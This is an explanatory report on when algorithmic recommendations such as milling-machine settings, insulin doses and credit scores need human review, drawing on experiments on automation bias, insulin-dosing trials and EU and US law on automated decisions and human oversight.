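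The doctors and the AI together were probably more accurate than either alone. If the doctors kept their first answer whenever they didn't switch to the AI's, the rates from Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment imply a combined accuracy of about 78 to 83 per cent, depending on the doctors' trust in the AI. The doctors alone reached 74 per cent and the AI 71. These conditions are ideal for combining their answers, because the two were about equally accurate and their errors were unrelated.

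When people are much less accurate than the AI, their review may add little. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, people solved 24.6 per cent of visual puzzles on their own. With help from an AI that was right on 60 per cent, they solved 53.5 to 60.5 per cent, depending on what they saw besides its answer. The researchers calculated afterwards that accuracy would have reached 69.5 per cent if they had used the AI's answer whenever its top option was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer otherwise. This supports selective review, although they based the calculation on existing answers and didn't test the rule on new people.

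### What improves review

Among attempts to improve how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis counted seven positive effects, five negative ones, and six cases with no explicit effect. A plant therefore can't assume that an extra explanation or warning will help its engineers.

A common suggestion is that reviewers decide before seeing the AI's advice. Lee and Chew cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which this kind of intervention reduced over-reliance. The experiments with therapists and doctors can't confirm this benefit for professionals, because all participants decided first. Deciding first also isn't enough by itself, since doctors with high trust still gave up their own answer for a wrong one in about a quarter of disagreements. An engineer who sees the recommended setting from the start may accept wrong recommendations even more often.

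Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may also make people less willing to change their minds. In Cohen and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer were 42 per cent lower for each additional point of confidence in the initial answer, on a five-point scale. This reluctance protects reviewers who are right, but leads those who are confidently wrong to reject good advice.

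Srinivasan and Thomason adapted the AI's behaviour to the user's trust. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it kept its answer but added a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of text. The researchers tested them on doctors and on laypeople answering science questions, and tested forced pauses only on laypeople.

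The table shows the effects at low and high trust in cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. The ranges cover one group of doctors and two groups of laypeople.

| Change | Effect on reliance | Effect on final accuracy | Required wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation when trust is low | 13–31% less rejection of correct advice | 10–19% higher | 15 seconds |
| Counter-explanation when trust is high | 10–23% less acceptance of wrong advice | 8–20% higher | Not stated |
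| Pause before deciding when trust is high | Less acceptance of wrong advice | Higher | 10 seconds |
| "AI is thinking" message when trust is low | No clear improvement | No improvement | 10 seconds |

Both kinds of explanation reduced the sum of the two error rates, so they did more than make people generally more trusting or more suspicious. Using each at the appropriate level of trust gave the best overall results for both doctors and laypeople. But the doctors' accuracy fell when the AI always showed a supporting explanation.

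For the milling machine, a useful counter-explanation might read, "1,350 rpm should prevent the power failure, but the machine has rarely run at this speed with such a small temperature gap." Software could draw this warning from production records, but not from the prediction model, which predicts "healthy".

A plant may find it hard to copy the adaptive method, which requires knowing how much the reviewer trusts the software. The participants reported their trust after every case, as soon as they learned the correct answer, but an engineer may not find out for weeks whether a setting was good. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each person's decisions and the AI's accuracy, but none of their methods identified high or low trust reliably. Always showing counter-explanations would avoid this problem, but they were less effective that way, and with an overconfident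 AI they made laypeople with high trust do worse.

The wording of the recommendation may also matter. Hussain and colleagues cite research by Adam and colleagues in which prescriptive advice biased decisions more than a description of predicted outcomes did. That suggests showing the engineer "predicted failure at 1,400 rpm and 65 Nm, none at 1,350 rpm and 62 Nm" instead of "set 1,350 rpm and 62 Nm". This leaves the engineer a decision to make but does not make the prediction more accurate.

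More careful review also takes longer. Counterfactuals added 21 seconds, or 43 per cent, to each of the therapists' decisions. An extra 21 seconds per check would add almost three hours of work for an engineer who checks 500 settings a day, and under a fixed deadline the engineer would have to shorten or skip some checks.

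## Field evidence on settings applied with and without human approval

Verma and colleagues, who worked at a firm that monitors machine-learning models, wrote in 2021 that counterfactual explanations were not yet widely used in industry. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) describes one organisation that used them for healthcare projects. Its developers sped up the search for counterfactuals, used the training data to steer it towards feasible cases, and gave experts a screen for setting constraints. The paper does not report what happened to patients.

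Counterfactuals are easier to obtain now. Microsoft includes them in a dashboard for its Azure customers, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EU-funded EXPLAIN project (2022–2025). The project also tried them with power-plant operators. When a sensor reading looked abnormal, a display showed how the signal should have looked, a comparison the operators otherwise make by hand. Most found this very helpful. The display helps operators locate faults but doesn't recommend settings.

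None of this work compares reviewed with unreviewed counterfactual advice. The closest field evidence comes from software that recommends insulin doses. This software is designed to keep blood sugar within a range, whereas counterfactual generators search for a small change that flips a prediction, so its failure rates don't transfer to them. The findings on how staff behave when they approve recommendations for real patients, and on what limits the damage from a bad recommendation, may transfer.

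### Doses that hospital staff could change

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studied 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals. Senior physicians chose the insulin doses for about half the patients. For the rest, software used hospital records to recommend doses for the next 24 hours, and physicians checked and confirmed them on morning rounds.

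Over five days, blood sugar was in the target range 76.4 per cent of the time with the software and 73.6 per cent with the physicians alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, so the software met the trial's standard of being no more than 6 points worse. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but because the software group had only 75 patients, the true risk of such an episode during a similar stay could be as high as about 4 per cent.

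The trial compared physician-reviewed software recommendations with physicians' own dosing, so it didn't directly test unreviewed doses. But the reviewing physicians adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations, so only about eight doses would have been different without review. The results are therefore almost as informative about unreviewed dosing, unless those eight changes prevented serious harm. Ying and colleagues don't explain why the physicians made them.

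As with VioGén, we can't tell from the approval rate what share of the bad recommendations was caught. If 2 per cent of the recommendations were bad, there were about 15 bad ones, and the physicians stopped at most eight of them, or 53 per cent. If only eight were bad, the physicians may have stopped them all. Either way, they made 95 checks for every dose they changed. That adds little work on a ward where a physician visits every patient each morning anyway, but it would add far more in a clinic that has to contact patients at home.

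Physicians had also chosen the type of insulin treatment for each patient before the software recommended anything. The trial excluded people who were pregnant, had severe heart, liver or kidney disease, or had surgery during their stay. A hospital that automated dosing would still need someone to decide which patients' doses the software may set.

Older trials found similar approval rates. In *Glucose control in intensive care* (2014), staff in two intensive care units overruled an algorithm's insulin dose in 59 of 3,285 cases. Some changes were trivial (no insulin instead of 0.6 units an hour) and others large (5 units instead of 15). Sometimes staff overruled the algorithm simply because they felt uneasy with the recommended rate.

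In Graz, 31 of the 33 nurses who answered a questionnaire rated the software's effectiveness favourably, compared with 2 of 18 in Zurich. Yet the two units did not differ significantly in how often they overruled it. Only about half of the nurses responded, but the result suggests that people may follow software they doubt, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that they trust it.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a trial of software that had learned a dosing strategy from data. Physicians treating 16 hospital patients adopted 90.2 per cent of its recommendations.

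In a more recent feasibility study, *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart* (2026), nurses accepted nearly all of the software's suggestions for long-acting background insulin but changed 15 per cent of the mealtime doses, usually by a small amount. A nurse at the bedside can see whether a patient is eating, which may explain the difference, though the researchers didn't test this. Four of the five changes to background insulin came on the first day, when the software presumably knew least about the patients. A hospital could therefore review every dose for new patients and check less often later.

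| Study | Who could change the dose | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| *Glucose control in intensive care* | Intensive care staff | 98.2% |
| *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* | Physicians | 90.2% |
| Ying and colleagues | Physicians | 98.9% |
| *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart* | Physicians | 94.2% |
| The same study | Nurses | 99.5% of background doses, 85.0% of mealtime doses |

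When staff changed a dose, they usually lowered it. In intensive care, 54 of the 59 changes were reductions, and reductions were also typical in the 2026 study. Lower doses protect patients from low blood sugar, the more urgent danger, but may leave their blood sugar too high. Nobody knows whether the lower doses were better, because a patient can't receive both the recommended dose and the reduced one. If reviewers mainly reduce large doses, a limit on how far the software may raise a dose could replace some of their corrections.

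### Pump settings that change every few weeks

Outside hospital, a bad setting can stay in place for weeks. DreaMed Advisor Pro analyses data from a patient's insulin pump and glucose sensor and recommends new pump settings. According to Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020), researchers randomly assigned 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes to adjustments guided by this software or by specialist physicians, every three weeks for six months.

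Blood sugar was in the target range 50.2 per cent of the time with the software and 51.6 per cent with the physicians, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. The software met the trial's standard for being no worse than the physicians. Very low readings made up 1.3 per cent of the total with the software and 1.0 per cent with the physicians. Three severe events occurred in the physicians' group and none in the software group. This is weak evidence that the software is safer, because if the events happened to three different patients, a split this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

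The NextDREAM Consortium, which organised the trial, also reports in *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020) that HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several months, fell by a statistically significant 0.32 percentage points with the software and a non-significant 0.19 points with the physicians. But the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this doesn't establish that the software did better. A charitable trust funded the study through the software's maker.

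The consortium reports that physicians in the software group were highly satisfied with the software. Physicians were therefore evidently involved in that group too, so the trial isn't evidence that patients can safely receive unreviewed settings. The registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of the Dreamed Advisor Pro for Automated Insulin Pump Setting Adjustments*, doesn't specify whether they could override a recommendation. In a separate study with 35 participants, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *DreaMed Advisor Pro System in Subjects With Type 1 Diabetes*, a physician had to approve each treatment plan and could override it for safety reasons.

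Specialists may also disagree about what a good setting is. In *Adjustment of insulin pump settings in Type 1 diabetes management*, Nimri, Oron and colleagues had 17 physicians from 11 countries recommend pump adjustments from patients' data. The physicians agreed with each other on the direction of a change only about half the time, and the software agreed with them about as often. Because physicians disagree this often, an override is poor evidence that a recommendation was bad.

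If physicians who work independently often choose opposite changes, but physicians who see the software's doses accept 99 per cent of them, approval in the hospital study may mean only that a dose seemed tolerable. The comparison is rough, since one study concerned pump settings and the other daily doses in hospital. A plant could check for the same effect by asking two engineers to choose settings before either sees the generator's.

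Other dosing software has had mixed results. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (2025) reports a 12-week trial with 84 adults in which weekly recommendations lowered HbA1c by 0.40 percentage points more than an ordinary dose calculator did, with no reported severe events. But a trial by Bisio and colleagues found no significant benefit from real-time dosing advice, according to the review *Utility and precision evidence of technology* (2023). Neither trial compared the same advice with and without human review.

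### A trial that sent settings straight to patients

One trial came much closer to that comparison. The registration for ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Advisor Pro Direct Study* describes a plan to send the software's pump settings to patients without a physician's review. A technical employee would first check each patient's glucose data against preset safety criteria. If the data met any of them, a physician would have to approve the settings. Otherwise, the settings would go directly to the patient.

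This is selective review, with a rule that uses measured blood sugar instead of the software's confidence, which avoids the calibration problem. A recommendation can still be dangerous when past readings look normal, for example if the patient has just started a new exercise routine.

According to Syfrah, a website that republishes trial records, the trial began in December 2020 and ended three years later, and the registry lists it as terminated. The record gives neither results nor a reason for the termination. A trial can stop early because of harm, slow recruitment or lack of money, so the termination isn't evidence for or against unreviewed settings.

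Even a completed trial would not have answered the main question. Patients in the comparison group received ordinary care, in which they had to contact a physician themselves to get a change unless a safety problem had arisen. The two groups therefore differed in how often they received new settings, who chose those settings and who checked them. More frequent adjustments alone could have produced a better result for the software.

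A cleaner experiment would use one generator, randomly send some of its recommendations to a reviewer and apply the rest directly. It would have to be large. If 2 per cent of recommended settings are bad and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, review reduces the share of bad settings applied from 2 per cent to 0.8 per cent. A plant would need about 1,500 recommendations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. That is feasible for a factory with cheap parts, but a clinic would need more recommendations because several doses for the same patient aren't independent.

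### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Closed-loop systems adjust an insulin pump automatically, using readings from a glucose sensor. Most patients still tell the system when they are about to eat, which is called hybrid closed loop. Nobody approves the individual adjustments, so in this respect these systems are closer to full automation than any of those above.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials of AI in insulin treatment. The review found no increase in severe low blood sugar or other serious events, but the trials were mostly small and short and tested very different systems.

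One of the trials, by Pryor and colleagues, tested a fully closed loop with six adults. Each spent a week with their usual hybrid system and a week with a small neural network that controlled the pump. With the network, participants' blood sugar was in the target range 67.7 per cent of the time when they didn't announce meals and 70.5 per cent when they announced them in a simplified way. Six people are too few to establish a difference, but the trial illustrates how a human can help by reporting a meal before the sensor can detect its effect, while leaving the dose to the software. A milling operator could likewise report a rattling spindle without judging whether 1,350 rpm is a good setting.

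Pryor and colleagues could also test the network against a trusted standard, because they had built it to imitate an established control algorithm. In a comparison on past data, 99 per cent of its small doses were within about 0.03 units of the original's. When blood sugar was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous, the two never differed. A developer can test a counterfactual generator the same way if an established controller already exists, but often there isn't one, which is why people at the plant want the generator.

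The researchers remotely monitored the safety of participants using the pump, so the trial doesn't show what happens when nobody is watching. Six person-weeks are also far too few to rule out a rare but severe failure.

Unreviewed doses from closed-loop pumps are acceptable partly because each dose is small and the next reading soon follows. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, but it can stop adding more. A three-week pump setting or a large injection leaves much less room for correction, so the safety of closed-loop pumps is weak evidence about the safety of a generator that recommends one large change.

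### Why process plants keep operators in charge

Operators in the EXPLAIN project's power-plant tests wanted AI to alert them and leave any action to them. They also wanted to open the dashboard only when they needed it. These are preferences, and the project didn't measure whether the plant ran better under the operators' control. Human control can also produce errors. The guidebook attributes missed defects and false alarms in electronics manufacturing to inspection by hand or with older software.

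The guidebook gives a stronger reason for caution in pulp production, where a change can take several hours to have a visible effect. An operator who applies a bad setting may make a second change before seeing the result of the first. Simulation doesn't fully capture outside disturbances or the natural variation of the process, so EXPLAIN Project concludes that operators can't fully trust adjustments from simulated control models. The same limit applies to the compressor-tuning method until someone tests it on a real compressor.

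Process plants already use a lot of automation that acts without a person approving each action. In model predictive control, for example, software uses a model of the process to plan and make adjustments. But operators may lose confidence in such a controller and switch it off, a known problem that Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues describe in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (2021). They expected machine learning mostly to recommend decisions and leave the action to people, but offered this as a thesis that needed testing. Several of them worked for ABB, which sells automation to these plants.

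An off switch is a crude form of review because it stops all settings, good and bad, for as long as the controller stays off. In the earlier calculation, the catch rate and the false rejection rate would both rise to 100 per cent. Operators would lose less if they could block one type of recommendation and keep the rest. This would also help with complex models, because retraining one can take hours or days, and until then the generator may repeat a bad recommendation that an operator has already reported.

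Operators' reports can be wrong. People with different experience may label the same situation differently, so the guidebook suggests that plants give more weight to experienced staff or have experts check the reports. It also advises plants to consider whether simple rules or ordinary process optimisation would be enough.

### Feedback, limits and fallback

The insulin and process-plant cases differ most in how long a bad setting can continue. To calculate how this affects the choice between automation and review, suppose a bad setting on the milling machine costs 1,000 for every hour it runs. The total cost of 1,000 in the earlier example then corresponds to one hour. The table keeps the other invented figures, a failure rate of 2 per cent and a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of bad settings.

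| Time until the bad setting stops | Cost of a bad setting | Value with automation | Value with review | Failure rate above which review is better than automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50 | 48 | 33.7 | 43% |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 29 | 26.1 | 2.5% |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | −51 | −5.9 | 0.5% |

If a sensor stops the machine after three minutes, review costs more than it saves, even with a fairly unreliable generator. If the damage goes unnoticed for five hours, the plant would do best to keep its current settings, because changing them loses money even with review. Faster detection may therefore be a better use of money than reviewers. However, the calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily, and a sensor doesn't help if the first wrong movement breaks the spindle.

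Along with a fast alarm, the controller needs a safe setting to switch to. The previous setting may be unsafe, because a counterfactual generator replaces settings that the model predicts will fail. On the milling machine, going back from 1,350 rpm and 62 Nm to 1,400 rpm and 65 Nm would replace a heat failure with a power failure. The controller should instead stop the machine or switch to a setting that engineers have already tested, such as 1,450 rpm and 40 Nm. At about 6,070 W, that setting is far from both power limits and fast enough to avoid the heat failure, though it may slow production.

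Hard limits are most useful against large jumps. An intensive care nurse who sees a recommendation of 15 units an hour and gives 5 is probably reacting to the size of the dose. Software can run a similar check at any hour by holding every dose above a threshold until someone approves it. A threshold can't catch a small change that is wrong for the patient at that moment, which is why closed-loop systems also depend on frequent measurement.

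These safeguards suggest a gradual release. Ying and colleagues' system went through one: the developers first compared it with physicians on past records, then ran a small trial, and only then started the randomised trial, in which physicians still confirmed every dose. A plant could follow a similar order:

1. The generator records its recommendations while engineers run the machine as usual.
2. Engineers approve each recommendation, and the plant records what happened.
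3. The controller applies small changes on cheap parts, with a sensor and a tested fallback setting.
4. The plant allows larger changes, and goes back a step after a new product, a new tool supplier or a retrained model.

The plant should move to the third stage only when the settings it applied in the second stage have failed rarely enough, even if its engineers approved nearly all of them.

### Loss of skill

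Falling back on a human works only if that person can still do the job. Kotriwala and colleagues, citing Gamer and colleagues, write that process plants are extensively automated while production is stable, but that operators get little support during start-ups, shutdowns and disturbances. Operators' expertise also depends heavily on their experience in that particular plant. If a counterfactual generator takes over the routine adjustments, new operators will have had less practice when the first serious disturbance comes.

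Doctors could lose skill in the same way. Stuart Weinzimer, a researcher in the NextDREAM trial, told Healio that the software frees clinicians from "the mundanities of dose adjustment" so they can focus on education and counselling. That is a benefit, but junior doctors learn to adjust doses by doing it many times. If they lost that skill, the catch rate would also fall, which under the invented costs can turn review from the best option into a losing one.

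The insulin trials can't show whether physicians become worse at choosing doses after using the software, because they measured patients' blood sugar and safety, not physicians' skill without it. Ying and colleagues' trial also lasted only five days, which would be too short to detect a decline. To measure one, a hospital would have to test physicians without the software before and after a long period of use, and compare them with colleagues who never had it. Without that comparison group, a decline could also come from sicker patients, staff turnover or a heavier workload. Physicians may also do worse on the test because they make less effort when the software is off, not because they have lost skill.

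Software might also help people learn. Kotriwala and colleagues suggest that an AI system could capture experts' knowledge through dialogue and pass it on to new staff. This too is untested, and it would depend on people questioning the advice instead of just approving it. Having engineers choose a setting before they see the generator's, as suggested earlier, would help with this. It would also show whether they could take over if the plant had to switch the generator off.

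## What the law requires of human review

EU and US law seldom require an expert to approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. More often, they let people ask for human intervention afterwards, or require that someone be able to understand, override and stop the software. The level of protection depends on whether the recommendation concerns a machine, a patient or a borrower.

### When a score counts as an automated decision

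Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation can easily put an employee at the end of such a process, so the scope of Article 22 depends on how much that employee has to contribute.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this question in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. It told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

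The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. Because lenders drew so strongly on the score, the CJEU held that calculating it was itself an automated decision. If it had ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender generally couldn't have explained it.

The ruling therefore depends on a factual finding about what lenders do, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. It may not apply in the same way to a lender whose staff often overrule low scores.

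The case involved two separate companies, but the same reasoning could apply to an organisation whose own reviewer nearly always agrees with its software. If so, adding that reviewer wouldn't take the decision outside Article 22. Because the test concerns the software's influence, not the quality of the review, even a careful reviewer might seem to add nothing when most of the recommendations are good. An organisation should therefore keep records of what its reviewers checked and which recommendations they stopped.

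The CJEU interprets the GDPR rule as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, although Leemann and colleagues described it as a right to object. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by EU or national law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This amounts to selective review in which the person affected picks the cases, usually after the decision. For health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

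In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate bill, so organisations that rely on these exceptions should check the current text.

### Whether a counterfactual is a sufficient explanation

People subject to such decisions are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a 2025 case in which an Austrian operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the banking-law site CDBF, a court in Vienna had wanted the customer to receive, among other things, the data and the mathematical formula behind the score.

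The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. The company must explain simply which personal data it used and by what criteria. For a credit score, it may be enough to tell the person how a change in their data would have altered the outcome, though SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* says only that this could be appropriate.

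A counterfactual describes such a change, so it can sometimes satisfy the rule. Whether it helps the applicant depends on what went wrong. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan at an income of £50,000. If she already earns £52,000, she can see that the bank has the wrong figure. But if the bank has wrongly recorded a late payment, this counterfactual won't reveal the error, because it changes only her income. The bank would be more likely to satisfy the rule if it also listed the data it used and explained how each item affected the result.

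The explanation must also be true of the model that made the decision, so a counterfactual generated with a simpler approximation needs checking on the original model first.

A counterfactual can explain a decision well even when the applicant cannot act on it. A 30-year-old who is told "You would have been approved if you were 45" cannot change their age, but the explanation may help them challenge the refusal as age discrimination. Generators that hide unchangeable features to make their advice actionable could therefore remove the evidence an applicant needs.

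A company can't refuse to explain just by claiming trade secrecy. CDBF reports that the company can be required to give the disputed information to an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its own rules on human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

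- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation
- stop the system in a safe state
- remain aware of automation bias.

These duties require more than an "approve" button. An engineer can't understand the limits of the milling generator without knowing that its training data contains hardly any runs just below 1,380 rpm. A stop button that only restores the previous setting may not leave the machine in a safe state.

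Article 14 requires a person to approve each output only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In those cases, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. For other systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Selective review or automation within pre-approved limits could therefore comply, as long as somebody can intervene.

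The rule on automation bias is probably the weakest. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, the Act neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to make people aware of it is hard to enforce. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a hospital from giving clinicians only ten seconds to review each dose.

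The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to have the organisation using the system explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the system's output, so it can apply even if a person made the final choice. This fills a gap in the GDPR, where genuine human review can take a decision outside Article 22, so that the applicant loses the right to the information that comes with that article.

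AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR, partly because it covers only some systems and some kinds of harm. The article matters most for applicants whose cases a loan officer actually considered.

### Which uses the AI Act covers, and from when

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the human oversight rules in Article 14 of the AI Act, so they do not yet apply as of December 2026.

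| Use | When it counts as high-risk | Oversight rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The system assesses people's creditworthiness | From 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | The AI is the device or a safety component of it, and an outside body must assess the device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Factory machinery | The AI is the machine or a safety component of it, and an outside body must assess the machine | Through separate machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 |

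The condition about outside assessment comes from the Act's general rule for products. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains this rule. For machinery, the Omnibus leaves it to the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation.

Many systems may be exempt from these rules for longer. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and keep using it without meeting Article 14. Whether routine retraining would count as such a change is open to argument.

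Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus didn't postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems covers Article 86 too. Probably few borrowers can rely on it yet.

### How US law handles reasons and review

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant has lived at their address for too short a time, and it doesn't have to name a target that would lead to approval. These rules also don't require a person to review the refusal.

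US refusal notices therefore resemble the reason codes that Upadhyay and colleagues tested. Those codes helped people most when a counterfactual didn't suit their circumstances. A lender can add a counterfactual voluntarily, but sending one instead of the reasons would be risky, because the nearest counterfactual may change only the applicant's income, which is easy to change, even if late payments were the main reason for the refusal.

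Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate software that supports clinical decisions as a medical device if the software meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

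A counterfactual alone would hardly meet the last condition. A physician told that the model predicts normal blood sugar with two more units of insulin would know what the model computes, but not why the dose should work in this patient. The physician would also need to know which inputs the software used, how it reached the dose and what evidence supports the method.

The FDA's test is whether a professional can review the recommendation, not whether they do so or how many errors they catch. If software fails the test, the FDA can regulate it as a device, which may require evidence of safety before sale. The EU, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight, and meeting this requirement doesn't exempt them from regulation.

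### A machine setting, an insulin dose and a loan

These review requirements probably don't apply to the milling generator. Article 22 doesn't cover a decision about a cutter's speed, and neither of the US rules concerns factories. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for performance optimisation or quality control isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A heat failure that spoils a part wouldn't meet that condition, but a speed that could shatter the tool and injure the operator might. The Act's general definition also includes danger to property, so a manufacturer can't rule out that a wrecked spindle would count.

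Ordinary workplace-safety law still applies, but otherwise the plant can choose between review and automation based on costs and failure rates. Software that assigns work to employees, such as the system Le and colleagues tested, is more likely to need oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes workforce management, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the rules for those uses apply from December 2027.

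What the law requires for an insulin dose depends heavily on who receives the recommendation. If a physician on a ward really decides each dose, Article 22 doesn't apply. But where physicians accept nearly every recommendation, as in the trial by Ying and colleagues, a hospital might have to show that the physicians did more than confirm them. If a pump delivers the dose without a physician, the manufacturer or clinic would be wise to obtain the patient's explicit consent, because the software uses health data. It is less clear whether a dose counts as a "decision" if it appears on a phone and the patient is free to ignore it.

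From August 2028, the human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU AI Act should cover dosing software that needs outside assessment as a medical device. They wouldn't require a clinician to approve every small dose from a closed-loop pump. But a patient at home has no professional duty to oversee the pump, so the manufacturer has to build in most of the safeguards, such as dose limits and a safe way to stop. The requirements may change before they take effect, because the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where medical-device law already protects patients well enough. Article 86 wouldn't entitle the patient to an explanation, because it covers only the Act's list of sensitive uses, not medical devices as such.

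In the US, a system like GlyTwin would probably count as a medical device even if a physician checked the doses it recommends, because it analyses signals from a glucose sensor. If it sent its advice straight to patients, it would also fail the condition that exempt software advise health professionals.

Alice, the mortgage applicant, has the most rights, but they mainly concern the refusal. If she had applied to an EU bank and an automated score had largely decided the outcome, she could ask for an explanation, demand that a person review her case and contest the result. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, listed systems that profile people always count as high-risk, so the bank couldn't avoid the AI Act's later rules by describing its scoring system as a minor aid.

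None of these rules requires an expert to check the advice Alice gets afterwards. If the bank tells her to earn $10,000 more, that figure must accurately explain the refusal, and software can verify that it does. The judgments don't oblige the bank to lend to her once she earns that much, or to consider whether she could repay the loan.

### Whether oversight rules expect too much of reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that requiring a reviewer makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. He proposes that institutions first show that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then submit both to democratic review.

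In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, similarly warns that people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it.

Green studied government policies, but his criticism also applies to the rules for companies. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's test sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A hospital could meet a formal requirement with reviewers who understand the software and have the authority to override it, even if they miss most bad doses. The experiments with professionals suggest this risk is realistic, since even experienced therapists became less accurate after seeing wrong AI outputs.

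Defenders of review can reply that, besides catching errors, it gives the applicant a named person who must answer for the decision and has the power to change it. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants explanations under Article 86 to let consumers challenge AI decisions effectively. Austria's social affairs ministry says in a manual (Sozialministerium, 2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

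This reply is persuasive for loans. Alice knows her own income and payment history, so she can point out an error that a loan officer would have missed, and the bank can still reverse its refusal. The officer must have the time and authority to correct the mistakes applicants report, but doesn't have to find every mistake unaided.

It is much weaker for insulin. Contesting a dose the following week doesn't undo it, and naming the clinician who approved it doesn't make it safer. For doses, the advance evidence Green demands is the better safeguard. A hospital could provide it by giving its clinicians recommendations it knows are bad and reporting how many they stop.
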